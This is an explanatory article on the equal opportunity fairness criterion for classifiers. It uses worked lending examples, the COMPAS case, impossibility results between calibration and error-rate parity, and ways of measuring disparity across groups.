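# Equal Opportunity in Classification and the Trade-off between Error and Disparity

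## Classifiers, groups and kinds of error

Equal opportunity is a fairness standard for automated yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or interview a job applicant. It requires that people who merit the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, amid concern that machine-made scores in credit, employment and criminal justice would repeat or worsen existing discrimination. A 2014 White House report had warned that this could happen inadvertently. Hardt, Price and Srebro were also dissatisfied with demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups regardless of the true outcomes. A lender can meet that requirement while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and a perfect predictor fails it whenever one group repays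 more often.

Equalizing the groups' chances, as equal opportunity requires, usually means more mistakes overall, and much of the later research tries to establish how many more. The mistakes and the gap between groups are both calculated from the same small table of counts.

### One lender, two groups

A lender deciding on small loans, for example, knows features of each applicant such as income, length of credit history and past late payments. Each applicant also has a protected attribute, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared, here called A and B. The true outcome, whether the applicant will repay or default, is unknown when the lender decides. A model trained on past borrowers turns the features into a score, here from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a higher estimated chance of repayment. The lender accepts everyone who scores above a threshold it has chosen.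 The model and threshold together make a classifier.

In this example, repaying is the positive outcome and getting the loan is the positive decision. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that people who model loan default commonly label default as the "positive" class, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives.

Suppose 50 people apply from each group and the threshold is 50. The numbers are invented. (A real lender could not fill in the rows for refused applicants, since somebody who gets no loan never has the chance to repay it.)

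| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: would repay, accepted | 27 | 11 |
| False negative: would repay, refused | 3 | 9 |
| False positive: would default, accepted | 9 | 3 |
| True negative: would default, refused | 11 | 27 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

These counts give four rates. The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong. The base rate is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, which doesn't depend on the classifier. The true positive rate is the classifier's acceptance rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is its acceptance rate among people who would default.

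| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | (3 + 9) / 50 = 24% | (9 + 3) / 50 = 24% |
| Base rate | 30 / 50 = 60% | 20 / 50 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 27 / 30 = 90% | 11 / 20 = 55% |
| False positive rate | 9 / 20 = 45% | 3 / 30 = 10% |

The lender makes twelve mistakes in each group, so a comparison of error rates would show no disparity. But nine of the twelve in group A are loans to people who default, and the lender bears that loss. In group B, nine of the twelve are refusals of people who would have repaid. A reliable borrower has a 90% chance of getting a loan in group A but only slightly more than a 50% chance in group B.

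The arithmetic that allows this is simple:

error rate = base rate × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For group A that gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.24, and for group B it gives 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.24. Many wrongful refusals and few bad loans can add up to the same total as few wrongful refusals and many bad loans.

In the best-known dispute in the field, two groups had similar overall error rates but very different false positive rates. The dispute was over COMPAS, commercial software that scores criminal defendants for the risk that they will reoffend. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters matched the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to their arrest records over the next two years. The error rate, calculated from the published counts, is 36% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants.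 With "positive" meaning reoffending, as it does in those tables, the true positive rate is 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants, and the false positive rates are 45% and 23%.

The COMPAS figures can be restated to match the lending example, with a low-risk label as the favourable decision and no new arrest as the outcome that merits it. Among defendants who had no new arrest, 55% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants had received the low-risk label. ProPublica also reported that the software "correctly predicted" reoffending at similar rates, 63% and 59%. These figures measure precision, the share of people labelled higher-risk who went on to reoffend, rather than accuracy. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, defended it on related grounds, maintaining that a given score meant roughly the same probability of rearrest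 whatever the defendant's race.

### Moving the threshold

If a score is the true probability of repayment, a threshold of 50% minimizes error, a standard result stated in *Classification*, because applicants are more likely to repay than default only when their score is above 50%. A lender may well have other aims. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the 2016 paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. A loan then breaks even on average when the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, because 0.7 × $300 equals 0.3 × $700.

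The invented applicants behave much the same way. The next table shows how many applicants the lender accepts at three thresholds, with the true and false positive rates in brackets.

| Threshold | A: repayers accepted, of 30 | A: defaulters accepted, of 20 | B: repayers accepted, of 20 | B: defaulters accepted, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 18 (60%) | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| 50 | 27 (90%) | 9 (45%) | 11 (55%) | 3 (10%) |
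| 30 | 30 (100%) | 15 (75%) | 18 (90%) | 15 (50%) |

A threshold of 50 produces 24 mistakes across the two groups, compared with 30 at a threshold of 70 and 32 at a threshold of 30. But if the lender gains $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, the stricter threshold of 70 earns $5,200 and the threshold of 50 only $3,000. This is because the error count weighs both kinds of mistake equally, while the lender loses more by lending to someone who defaults than by rejecting someone who would have repaid.

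Each step down the table lets in more borrowers who repay and more who default. In group A, lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 adds nine who repay and seven who default. Lowering it again to 30 adds six more who default but only three more who repay. Plotting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis gives one point per threshold. The line through the points for all possible thresholds is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the lower left, where the threshold is too high for anyone to get a loan, and ends at the upper right, where everyone gets one. An uninformative score would give a straight diagonal between those corners. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the further the curve bulges towards the upper left.

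The area under the curve, or AUC, measures this bulge. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Drawing a curve for each group shows where the 35-point gap in true positive rates comes from. At a false positive rate of 10%, the true positive rate is 60% in group A and 55% in group B. Reaching a true positive rate of 90% means accepting a false positive rate of 45% in A and 50% in B. The two curves nearly coincide, so the score separates repayers from defaulters about equally well in both groups. The gap arises because a threshold of 50 falls far along A's curve but near the beginning of B's. Raising the shared threshold to 70 widens the gap to 40 points, and lowering it to 30 narrows the gap to 10. Separate thresholds for the two groups, the remedy Hardt and colleagues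 propose, could close it.

Real curves can also differ in shape. Hardt and colleagues drew them for about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 and found that the score predicted default more accurately for white people than for the minority groups. One possible reason for such a difference is scarce data. *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (Hardt, 2016) describes a group that contributes few examples and differs from everyone else in ways that matter to the prediction. Mistakes will probably be more common for that group.

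### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove the gap

In the example, the gap appears even though the lender applies one formula and one cut-off to everybody and does not need to know who belongs to which group. Hardt and colleagues found a real case in the credit data. A cut-off of 620, common for prime-rate loans, takes no account of race, but among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to meet it than white or Asian people. *Predictably unequal*, a paper on clinical prediction, points out that COMPAS did not use race as an input either.

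Deleting the attribute, which the literature calls "fairness through unawareness", is the remedy most people think of first. Its main weakness is redundant encoding, which means that other features, sometimes just one, carry the same information. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending, and adds that a feature may reveal the membership of only part of a group. A yes-or-no variable that is "no" for every non-member and "yes" for a few members carries little information about group membership on average, but it identifies those few with certainty.

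More often, information about group membership is spread over many features. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is poor evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many clues of that strength, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. If group membership helps predict the outcome, a model trained for accuracy will tend to infer it from the remaining features without being instructed to, and the resulting classifier can be practically the same as one that was given the attribute.

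Removing race and the features most correlated with it may not eliminate disparity in a model's predictions. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess simulated a mortgage lender using records of applications made in Boston in 1990. They trained a model on 2,000 borrowers, with about fifty variables each, and compared its predictions of default for 2,000 new borrowers. Much of the difference between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers persisted when they dropped race, and some remained when they also dropped the ten variables most correlated with race. Because the defaults were simulated, we can learn little about any actual lender from the size of the effect. The simulation also gave race no effect of its own on default, so the groups' predicted risks differed because their other characteristics did. This second source of disparity would remain even if a model could not guess anyone's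 race.

How much the other features reveal about a protected attribute depends on the data. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, tried to predict the sex of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan from the remaining columns and reached an AUC of at most 0.65. At that AUC, the model would rank a randomly chosen man and woman correctly about two times in three. This looks like a modest leak from a small set of features, though they present it as proof of deep structural bias. Their credit models also showed gaps close to zero on the usual fairness measures, so being able to partly predict sex from the other columns does not by itself establish that the decisions are unequal.

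Deleting the attribute can cause errors when the remaining features encode it only partly. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits 79,251 personal loans from an American online lending platform whose model excludes race and gender, as the law requires. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women were paying too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers were paying too little for theirs. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same features. Their model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

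Averaging is the likely cause. If women default less often than men with the same financial record, a model that cannot tell them apart gives both the same estimate, which overstates the women's risk of default and understates the men's. The audit concerned the price of loans, but if a lender only accepts or refuses applicants, the same error would lead it to refuse some women who would have repaid. Coots and colleagues found that including race and gender in the model would correct the estimates but would break American fair-lending law.

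## What equal opportunity requires and what it leaves out

A classifier satisfies equal opportunity when

P(accepted | positive outcome, group 0) = P(accepted | positive outcome, group 1)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so each side of the equation is one group's true positive rate. It places no condition on people whose true outcome is negative, such as applicants who would default.

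### Four criteria, one set of loans

Hardt and colleagues arrived at equal opportunity by loosening a stricter rule, equalized odds, which also requires each group to have the same acceptance rate among people whose true outcome is negative (the false positive rate). Demographic parity compares only overall acceptance rates.

Calibration applies to the score, not to the decision. A score is calibrated by group if, in each group, 70% of people with a score of 70 repay, and likewise for every other score. The nearest equivalent for decisions is predictive parity, which requires equal precision, meaning that accepted applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. *Classification* traces an idea related to calibration back to 1960s research on bias in college admission tests.

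The lender's single threshold of 50 left a gap of 35 percentage points between the groups' true positive rates. Keeping the threshold at 50 for group A and lowering it to 30 for group B closes the gap.

| Rate compared | Criterion | Threshold 50 for both | Threshold 50 for A, 30 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity | A 90%, B 55% | A 90%, B 90% |
| False positive rate | Equalized odds, together with the row above | A 45%, B 10% | A 45%, B 50% |
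| Acceptance rate | Demographic parity | A 72%, B 28% | A 72%, B 66% |
| Share of accepted applicants who repay | Predictive parity | A 75%, B 79% | A 75%, B 55% |

The new thresholds meet equal opportunity exactly but miss equalized odds by five points and demographic parity by six. Predictive parity gets much worse, because a loan in group B is now far more likely to end in default than a loan in group A. Mistakes rise from 24 to 29.

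Moving a threshold doesn't change the scores, so it doesn't change their calibration. The lender's score was already not quite calibrated. Among applicants who score between 50 and 70, 9 out of 16 repay in group A and 7 out of 10 in group B, and the score underrates group B in the other bands too.

### The argument of 2016

Hardt and colleagues start from the perfect classifier. By definition, a lender that made no mistakes would have a true positive rate of 100% in every group, so equal opportunity never forbids complete accuracy. This is an attractive property in a fairness rule, but worthless classifiers also satisfy equal opportunity. Refusing everybody gives both groups a rate of 0%, and tossing a coin gives both 50%. The perfect classifier also satisfies equalized odds and calibration, so it gives a reason to prefer all three rules to demographic parity, but no reason to prefer equal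 opportunity to the other two.

Hardt and colleagues add that the criterion becomes easier to meet as the predictor becomes more accurate. This is true of a nearly perfect predictor, which makes too few mistakes for the groups to differ much, but improving a less accurate one can widen the gap. If the lender approved the three reliable borrowers it wrongly refuses in group A, it would make 21 mistakes instead of 24, but the gap would grow from 35 points to 45. Accuracy here also means agreement with the recorded outcomes, and one peer reviewer told Hardt and colleagues that assuming unbiased records was a major flaw.

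The 2016 paper's two objections to demographic parity are that it can forbid the perfect classifier and that it permits careless selection in one group. Equalized odds allows the perfect classifier, but it too pulls the groups' acceptance rates together whenever a classifier falls short of perfection. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved that any classifier meeting equalized odds obeys

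gap in acceptance rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

Under equalized odds, the gap between two groups' acceptance rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. If those rates are 90% and 45% in both groups and the base rates are 20 points apart, the acceptance rates differ by only nine points. The weaker the classifier, the closer equalized odds comes to demographic parity. Equal opportunity alone does not guarantee this relationship, because it allows the groups' false positive rates to differ.

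*Classification* considers a company that selects carelessly when hiring from one group. The employees it hires from that group do worse, and the group acquires a bad track record. This can happen without ill will, because the company may have more data about the other group.

Equal opportunity also permits careless selection. The lender could approve nine in ten group B applicants at random. On average, it would approve 18 of the 20 who would repay, which matches group A's rate of 90%, and 27 of the 30 who would default. Six in ten of those loans would default. Equalized odds would rule out this random selection, so the complaint about carelessness is an argument for equalized odds.

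Demographic parity also has uses that the 2016 argument omits. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional representation, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

The last premise concerns incentives. Under a single threshold, a lender whose model is bad at recognizing reliable borrowers in group B refuses many of them, and they can do nothing to improve the model. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve as large a share of reliable borrowers in group B as in group A. If it can't tell them from the others, it must also accept more people who default. In the example, approving seven more repayers in group B means lending to twelve more defaulters. The lender bears those losses and can reduce them by collecting better data. One of the 2016 reviewers specifically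 praised this shift in power and incentives.

The lender could also comply by leaving group B's threshold at 50 and raising group A's to 70, which brings the true positive rates to 60% and 55%. This levelling down nearly closes the gap by refusing nine reliable borrowers in group A, and nobody in group B gains. At the earlier profit and loss per loan, levelling down earns $5,200, while lowering group B's threshold loses $3,300. A better model would still be worth having, but until the lender has one, group A's reliable borrowers bear part of the burden.

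The incentive is also weak when the disadvantaged group is small because, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, the cost of predicting a group badly under equal opportunity is proportional to the group's size. Equalized odds creates a stronger incentive, because the lender must classify everybody as poorly as the group it finds hardest to classify. Another reviewer doubted that this was fair, since a lender with perfect knowledge of one group could not use that knowledge. The incentive argument is a prediction about how companies would respond, and the 2016 paper gives no example of a company that responded by improving its model.

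### Which outcome counts as favourable

Leaving false positives unconstrained makes sense if the harm is being denied an opportunity. A reviewer objected that people who will default may then get loans more easily in one group than in the other. Hardt and colleagues accept that their rule can have this effect, but answer that the lender, who pays for it, is the one who can address it.

That answer depends on a false positive being an undeserved benefit. Where "positive" means that a defendant will reoffend, a false positive can mean more jail time for somebody who would have committed no crime. So applying the criterion requires first deciding which outcome merits the favourable decision. McNamara, writing about reoffending, uses "equality of opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, which is correct if the favourable decision is a low-risk label. Applying the formula to the labels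 in ProPublica's tables would instead equalize the share of reoffenders whom the software labels high-risk. A tool could satisfy that version while wrongly labelling Black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones.

Which label counts as the benefit can also depend on the purpose of the score. Chouldechova points out that some risk assessments are meant to direct help to the people most likely to reoffend, and names one that American federal courts use to plan supervision after conviction. In such cases the high-risk label may be the benefit, and equal opportunity would mean comparing, across groups, how often the people who need help receive that label.

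### Two scenarios with the same statistics

Equal opportunity depends only on the true outcome, the decision and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they do not depend on what the features mean or how the model uses them. To show what oblivious criteria leave out, they constructed two imaginary worlds, each with two equally large groups coded +1 and −1.

In one scenario, the lender knows two things about each applicant. The first is a marker of group membership, such as the language the applicant speaks at home, which equals +1 or −1. The second is a relevant measure, such as financial activity, which in both groups averages +1 among people who repay and −1 among people who default, with random variation around those averages. Because the groups repay at different rates, the most accurate score adds the marker to the measure. Two applicants with identical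 financial records but different markers then receive scores two points apart. Dropping the marker produces a score that satisfies equalized odds.

In the other world, repayment depends on income alone, measured on a scale with zero in the middle, and group +1 is richer on average. The most accurate score is income. It is the same for two people with the same income, but it fails equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to subtract one point from the income of everyone in the richer group and add one point to the income of everyone in the poorer group.

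Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the outcome, group, most accurate score and corrected score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. The figures below follow from their formulas, with a threshold of zero.

| Quantity, identical in both worlds | Group +1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of repaying at a most accurate score of 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
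| True positive rate, most accurate score | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate, most accurate score | 50% | 2% |
| True positive rate, corrected score | 84% | 84% |
| False positive rate, corrected score | 16% | 16% |

Most people would judge the two lenders differently. One lender profiles applicants by marking them down for the language they speak at home, and the correction stops this. The other looks only at income and doesn't seem to be profiling anyone, but in that case the correction itself treats people differently by group. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a form of "corrective discrimination". Yet any test based only on outcomes, scores and groups must give the same result for both lenders.

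Access to the features helps little. Income in the second world has the same distribution as the marker plus the measure in the first, so one dataset with all three columns would fit either account. An investigator would need to know what the columns mean and which influence the others.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that passing their test does not prove a classifier fair and that failing it does not prove it unfair. They regard a violation as a reason to investigate. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, use diagrams of which variables influence which, and they more harshly judge equalized odds and related criteria "ultimately misleading". The two worlds alone don't justify that judgment. In both, reliable borrowers in one group are about half as likely to get a loan as reliable borrowers in the other. The statistics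 measure that gap correctly, but we can't tell from them why it exists or what the lender ought to do.

The criterion also takes the circumstances before the decision as given. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish fair contests at single decision points from fair chances over a lifetime. If group −1 is poorer because of earlier exclusion, fewer of its members will be able to repay. Equal opportunity protects those who can repay but does nothing for those who can't because of that exclusion.

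### The conflict with calibration

In the income example, the most accurate score is equally informative in both groups but still fails equalized odds. This happens in general when base rates differ. To see why, suppose a lender gives each applicant a score of either 80 or 20, and each group has 30 applicants.

| Score | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
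| 80 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The score is perfectly calibrated because, in each group, 80% of the people who score 80 repay and 20% of those who score 20 do. Overall, 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay, so a larger share of group A must score 80 for the score to be calibrated. As a result, both repayers and defaulters are more likely to have high scores in group A. If the lender accepts everyone with a score of 80, the true positive rate is 89% in group A (16 of 18 repayers) and 67% in group B (8 of 12), while the false positive rate is 33% in group A (4 of 12 defaulters) and 11% in group B (2 of 18).

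Chouldechova showed that no choice of threshold can avoid this, using an identity that holds for any classifier:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

For group A this gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.89 = 0.33. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ in proportion to the first factor. In Chouldechova's version of the COMPAS data, where "positive" means reoffending, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

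Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with positive outcomes have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with negative outcomes. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The score in the example fails the last two, since repayers average 73 in group A and 60 in group B, and defaulters average 40 and 27. Similarly, a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

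Calibration and equal opportunity can coexist, although these theorems are often read as showing that they can't. The theorems rule out equal precision together with equality in *both* error rates, and equal opportunity equalizes only one. The lender could refuse a random quarter of the group A applicants who score 80. It would then accept 12 of the 18 repayers in group A and 8 of the 12 in group B, 67% in each case, and 80% of the loans in each group would still be repaid. Only the false positive rates would differ, at 25% in group A and 11% in group B. The drawback is that the lender would turn away four reliable borrowers at random and help nobody in group B.

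Alternatively, the lender could raise group B's true positive rate to 89% by also accepting two thirds of its members who score 20. Precision in group B would fall from 80% to about 46%, but the score would remain calibrated. *Classification* points out more generally that the proof does not apply when the error rates are measured on the decisions and calibration on the underlying score. So a lender can keep a calibrated score and satisfy equal opportunity, provided it treats the same score differently in different groups.

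Problems return if the score itself has to satisfy both conditions, for instance because a judge will read it. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated score can sometimes be made to satisfy one error condition, such as equal average scores among people with positive outcomes. To do this, the lender withholds information by replacing the score with the group's base rate for a random share of the better-treated group. In the example that share is 100%, so everybody in group A would receive a score of 60 and the lender could not use the score to tell them apart.

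Pleiss and colleagues proved that, if the original scores can't be improved, no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors than theirs. When they used their method to predict high incomes, it satisfied equal opportunity for men and women but widened the gap in false positives. On the COMPAS scores, they tried to equalize the average score of people who did not reoffend across racial groups, which is the counterpart of equal opportunity when a low-risk label is the favourable decision. This was impossible because the score for white defendants would have had to become less accurate than an uninformative one.

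Which condition to give up is a moral question, and the maxim of treating like cases alike doesn't settle it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, either side can appeal to the maxim, by comparing people who behave alike or people who score alike. The entry cites Hedden, who holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence in different groups. Hu replies that an imperfect score calibrated for one pair of groups cannot be calibrated for every other group their members belong to. Requiring calibration would also change little about current practice, according to *Classification*, because ordinary training tends to produce roughly calibrated scores whenever the features reveal group membership.

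### Changing behaviour instead of the classifier

The impossibility theorems treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them respond to the classifier. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying tax, knowing how an authority will judge them. Compliance has a private cost that varies from person to person. A favourable decision brings a benefit, whose size Penn and Patty call the stakes. Complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so people comply when

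cost ≤ stakes × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

An authority that can set different stakes for each group can avoid the conflict in two steps. First, it adds randomness to its decisions until each error rate is the same for both groups, which it can do without knowing the base rates. Then it raises the stakes for the group that complies less, until both groups comply equally often. With equal base rates and error rates, precision is equal too. This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which makes an exception for equal base rates. Penn and Patty show how an authority can bring that exception about.

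How acceptable this is depends on how the costs are distributed. In one of their examples, compliance costs average 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with the same spread. With no incentive, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. Both reach 50% if a favourable decision is worth nothing to the first group and a good deal to the second. Equal compliance requires unequal stakes here, because any given incentive persuades fewer people in the second group.

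If the first group's costs are more widely spread, setting the same stakes for everyone can raise compliance to 84% in both groups. But in a third example, where the group with the narrower spread has the lower costs, equal stakes equalize compliance only if the authority penalizes it. Compliance then falls from 50% and 84% to 16% in both groups.

The result depends on strong assumptions. People must know the rule before they act and be able to change the true outcome, so the result does not apply to medical diagnoses or past criminal history, as Penn and Patty note. It also assumes that the distribution of costs in each group stays fixed and that people want the favourable decision whether or not it is accurate. The authority must also be free to attach different consequences to the same decision. Penn and Patty offer the construction as proof that a solution exists and do not recommend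 it as a policy. A lender using it could give approved applicants in one group better terms than approved applicants in the other, and comparing true positive rates would not reveal the difference.

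## Measuring the gap between groups

A lender fails equal opportunity whether its groups' true positive rates differ by one percentage point or by 35. To weigh fairness against error, we need to measure how large the disparity is. The trade-off is usually drawn as a Pareto frontier, the set of combinations of error and disparity in which neither can fall without the other rising.

### Differences and ratios

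The usual number is the equal opportunity difference:

equal opportunity difference = | true positive rate in group A − true positive rate in group B |

At a shared threshold of 50, the lender's rates are 0.90 and 0.55, so the difference is 0.35. The vertical bars drop the sign. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) also uses the absolute difference, but estimates it from outcome probabilities instead of recorded outcomes. "Disparity" below means this absolute difference unless another measure is named.

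Other sources keep the sign. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) subtracts one group's rate from the other's, and the software library AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. If A is the privileged group, the lender's signed difference is −0.35. The sign shows which group is worse off, which helps when checking whether a correction has overshot. But signed gaps can cancel out when averaged. If a classifier has a gap of +0.05 on one test sample and −0.05 on another, its average gap is zero even though the groups differed on both samples.

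Some papers use the false negative rate instead, which is the share of people with positive outcomes whom the classifier refuses. It equals one minus the true positive rate, so the gap between groups is the same size. The lender's false negative rates are 0.10 and 0.45, which are also 0.35 apart. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, call this gap the "type II error disparity".

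Dividing one rate by the other gives a different picture. The ratios below put the lower rate over the higher one.

| True positive rates | Difference | Ratio of true positive rates | Ratio of false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

In both rows, the classifier refuses ten more of every 100 deserving people in one group than in the other. But in the second row, a deserving person in the better-treated group is twice as likely to be accepted as one in the other group, and only the ratio of true positive rates shows this.

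The best-known ratio test is the American "four-fifths rule" for employment, quoted in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018). It requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The rule concerns acceptance rates, but the audit toolkit *Aequitas* (2018) also offers 80% as one possible tolerance for ratios of other rates. If the rule were applied to true positive rates, the first row of the table would pass and the second would fail. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) mistakenly present the rule as a maximum difference of 0.2. Acceptance rates of 0.20 and 0.10 meet that limit but break the four-fifths rule, because the lower rate is only half the higher.

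Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend ratios unless an application gives a reason to prefer differences. Their argument rests on an identity:

1 − ratio = difference / higher rate

No rate exceeds 1, so a ratio of at least 0.8 means the difference is at most 0.2. But the ratio can be far from 1 even when the difference is small. False positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only one percentage point, yet one group has twice the rate of false alarms. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams why their papers had used differences, and all five said they had followed earlier work.

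For equal opportunity, however, the advice is incomplete because there are two possible ratios. Yeh and colleagues use the ratio of false negative rates, which reverses the ranking of the two cases, as the table shows. A lender that accepts 99% of reliable borrowers in one group and 98% in the other has a ratio of 0.99 if we count acceptances and 0.50 if we count refusals. The difference is one percentage point either way, so it is easier to compare across papers.

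### More than two groups

When there are more than two groups, the gaps between them can be combined in different ways. The software library Fairlearn reports the largest true positive rate minus the smallest. Agarwal and colleagues instead compare each group's rate with the overall rate, which for equal opportunity is the true positive rate among everyone with a positive outcome.

Suppose three groups have 100 repayers each and true positive rates of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The overall rate is 0.85. The largest deviation from the overall rate is 0.05, but the highest and lowest groups are 0.10 apart. The largest gap between two groups is at most twice the largest deviation, because both groups' rates are within that deviation of the overall rate.

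The two measures are often closer than that. If one group has 900 repayers and a rate of 0.90, and another has 100 repayers and a rate of 0.80, the overall rate is 0.89. The smaller group's rate is 0.09 below the overall rate and 0.10 below the larger group's.

A "tolerance of 0.05" can therefore mean two things, even within one library. In Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, a guide to the library's training methods, the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate, but the function that reports the equal opportunity difference compares groups with one another by default. A model can stay within a limit of 0.05 in training and still show a difference of 0.10 on the same data. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) state this factor of two in *BiMi Sheets*, a set of standard information sheets for bias mitigation methods. They also found that toolkits often omit such details from their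 documentation or scatter them across it.

Another variant, listed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022), measures each group's distance from the average of the groups' rates, ignoring group sizes. In the example with 900 and 100 repayers, that average is 0.85 and the largest deviation falls from 0.09 to 0.05. *Aequitas* divides each group's rate by that of a reference group, which may be the largest group or a historically favoured one, so the result depends on which group the auditor picks. Ferrara and colleagues discuss a measure that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Its drawback is that severe mistreatment of a small group barely affects the result.

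The largest pairwise gap also depends on how many groups the analyst compares. Adding a group can raise the gap or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. This matters for the experiments in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), which compare either two or four racial groups in American survey data.

### The equalized-odds violation

Cruz and Hardt measure the equalized-odds violation, which is the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. This is stricter than the equal opportunity difference. The lender from the earlier sections shows how far the two measures can differ. All figures are in percentage points.

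| Decision rule | Equal opportunity difference | Gap in false positive rates | Equalized-odds violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 50 for both groups | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Threshold 50 for A, 30 for B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Threshold 70 for A, 50 for B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Threshold 50 for A, a random nine in ten of B | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The violation is never smaller than the equal opportunity difference, so a low violation guarantees a low difference. The reverse is not true, as the random selection in the last row has a low difference but a high violation. Lowering B's threshold and levelling down by raising A's both produce a violation of five points, so the violation alone does not show which the lender chose.

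A frontier drawn with one measure can't be read as a frontier for the other. The abbreviation "EO" adds to the confusion, because Agarwal and colleagues use it for equalized odds and Fan and colleagues use it for equal opportunity.

### How much of a gap is chance

A true positive rate calculated from a test sample is an estimate based only on people with positive outcomes. If a group has 300 applicants and a base rate of 20%, its estimate is based on only 60 people.

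Suppose a lender accepts 850 of 1,000 repayers in group A and 45 of 60 in group B. The true positive rates are 85% and 75%, a gap of ten points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 60) = 0.057

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 11.2 points, on either side of the estimate, from −1.2 to 21.2 points. The data are consistent with anything from slightly better treatment of group B to a gap twice as large as the measured one.

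Nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B. Doubling the number of repayers in group A would reduce the margin only from 11.2 points to 11.1, while quadrupling the number in group B would reduce it to 5.9.

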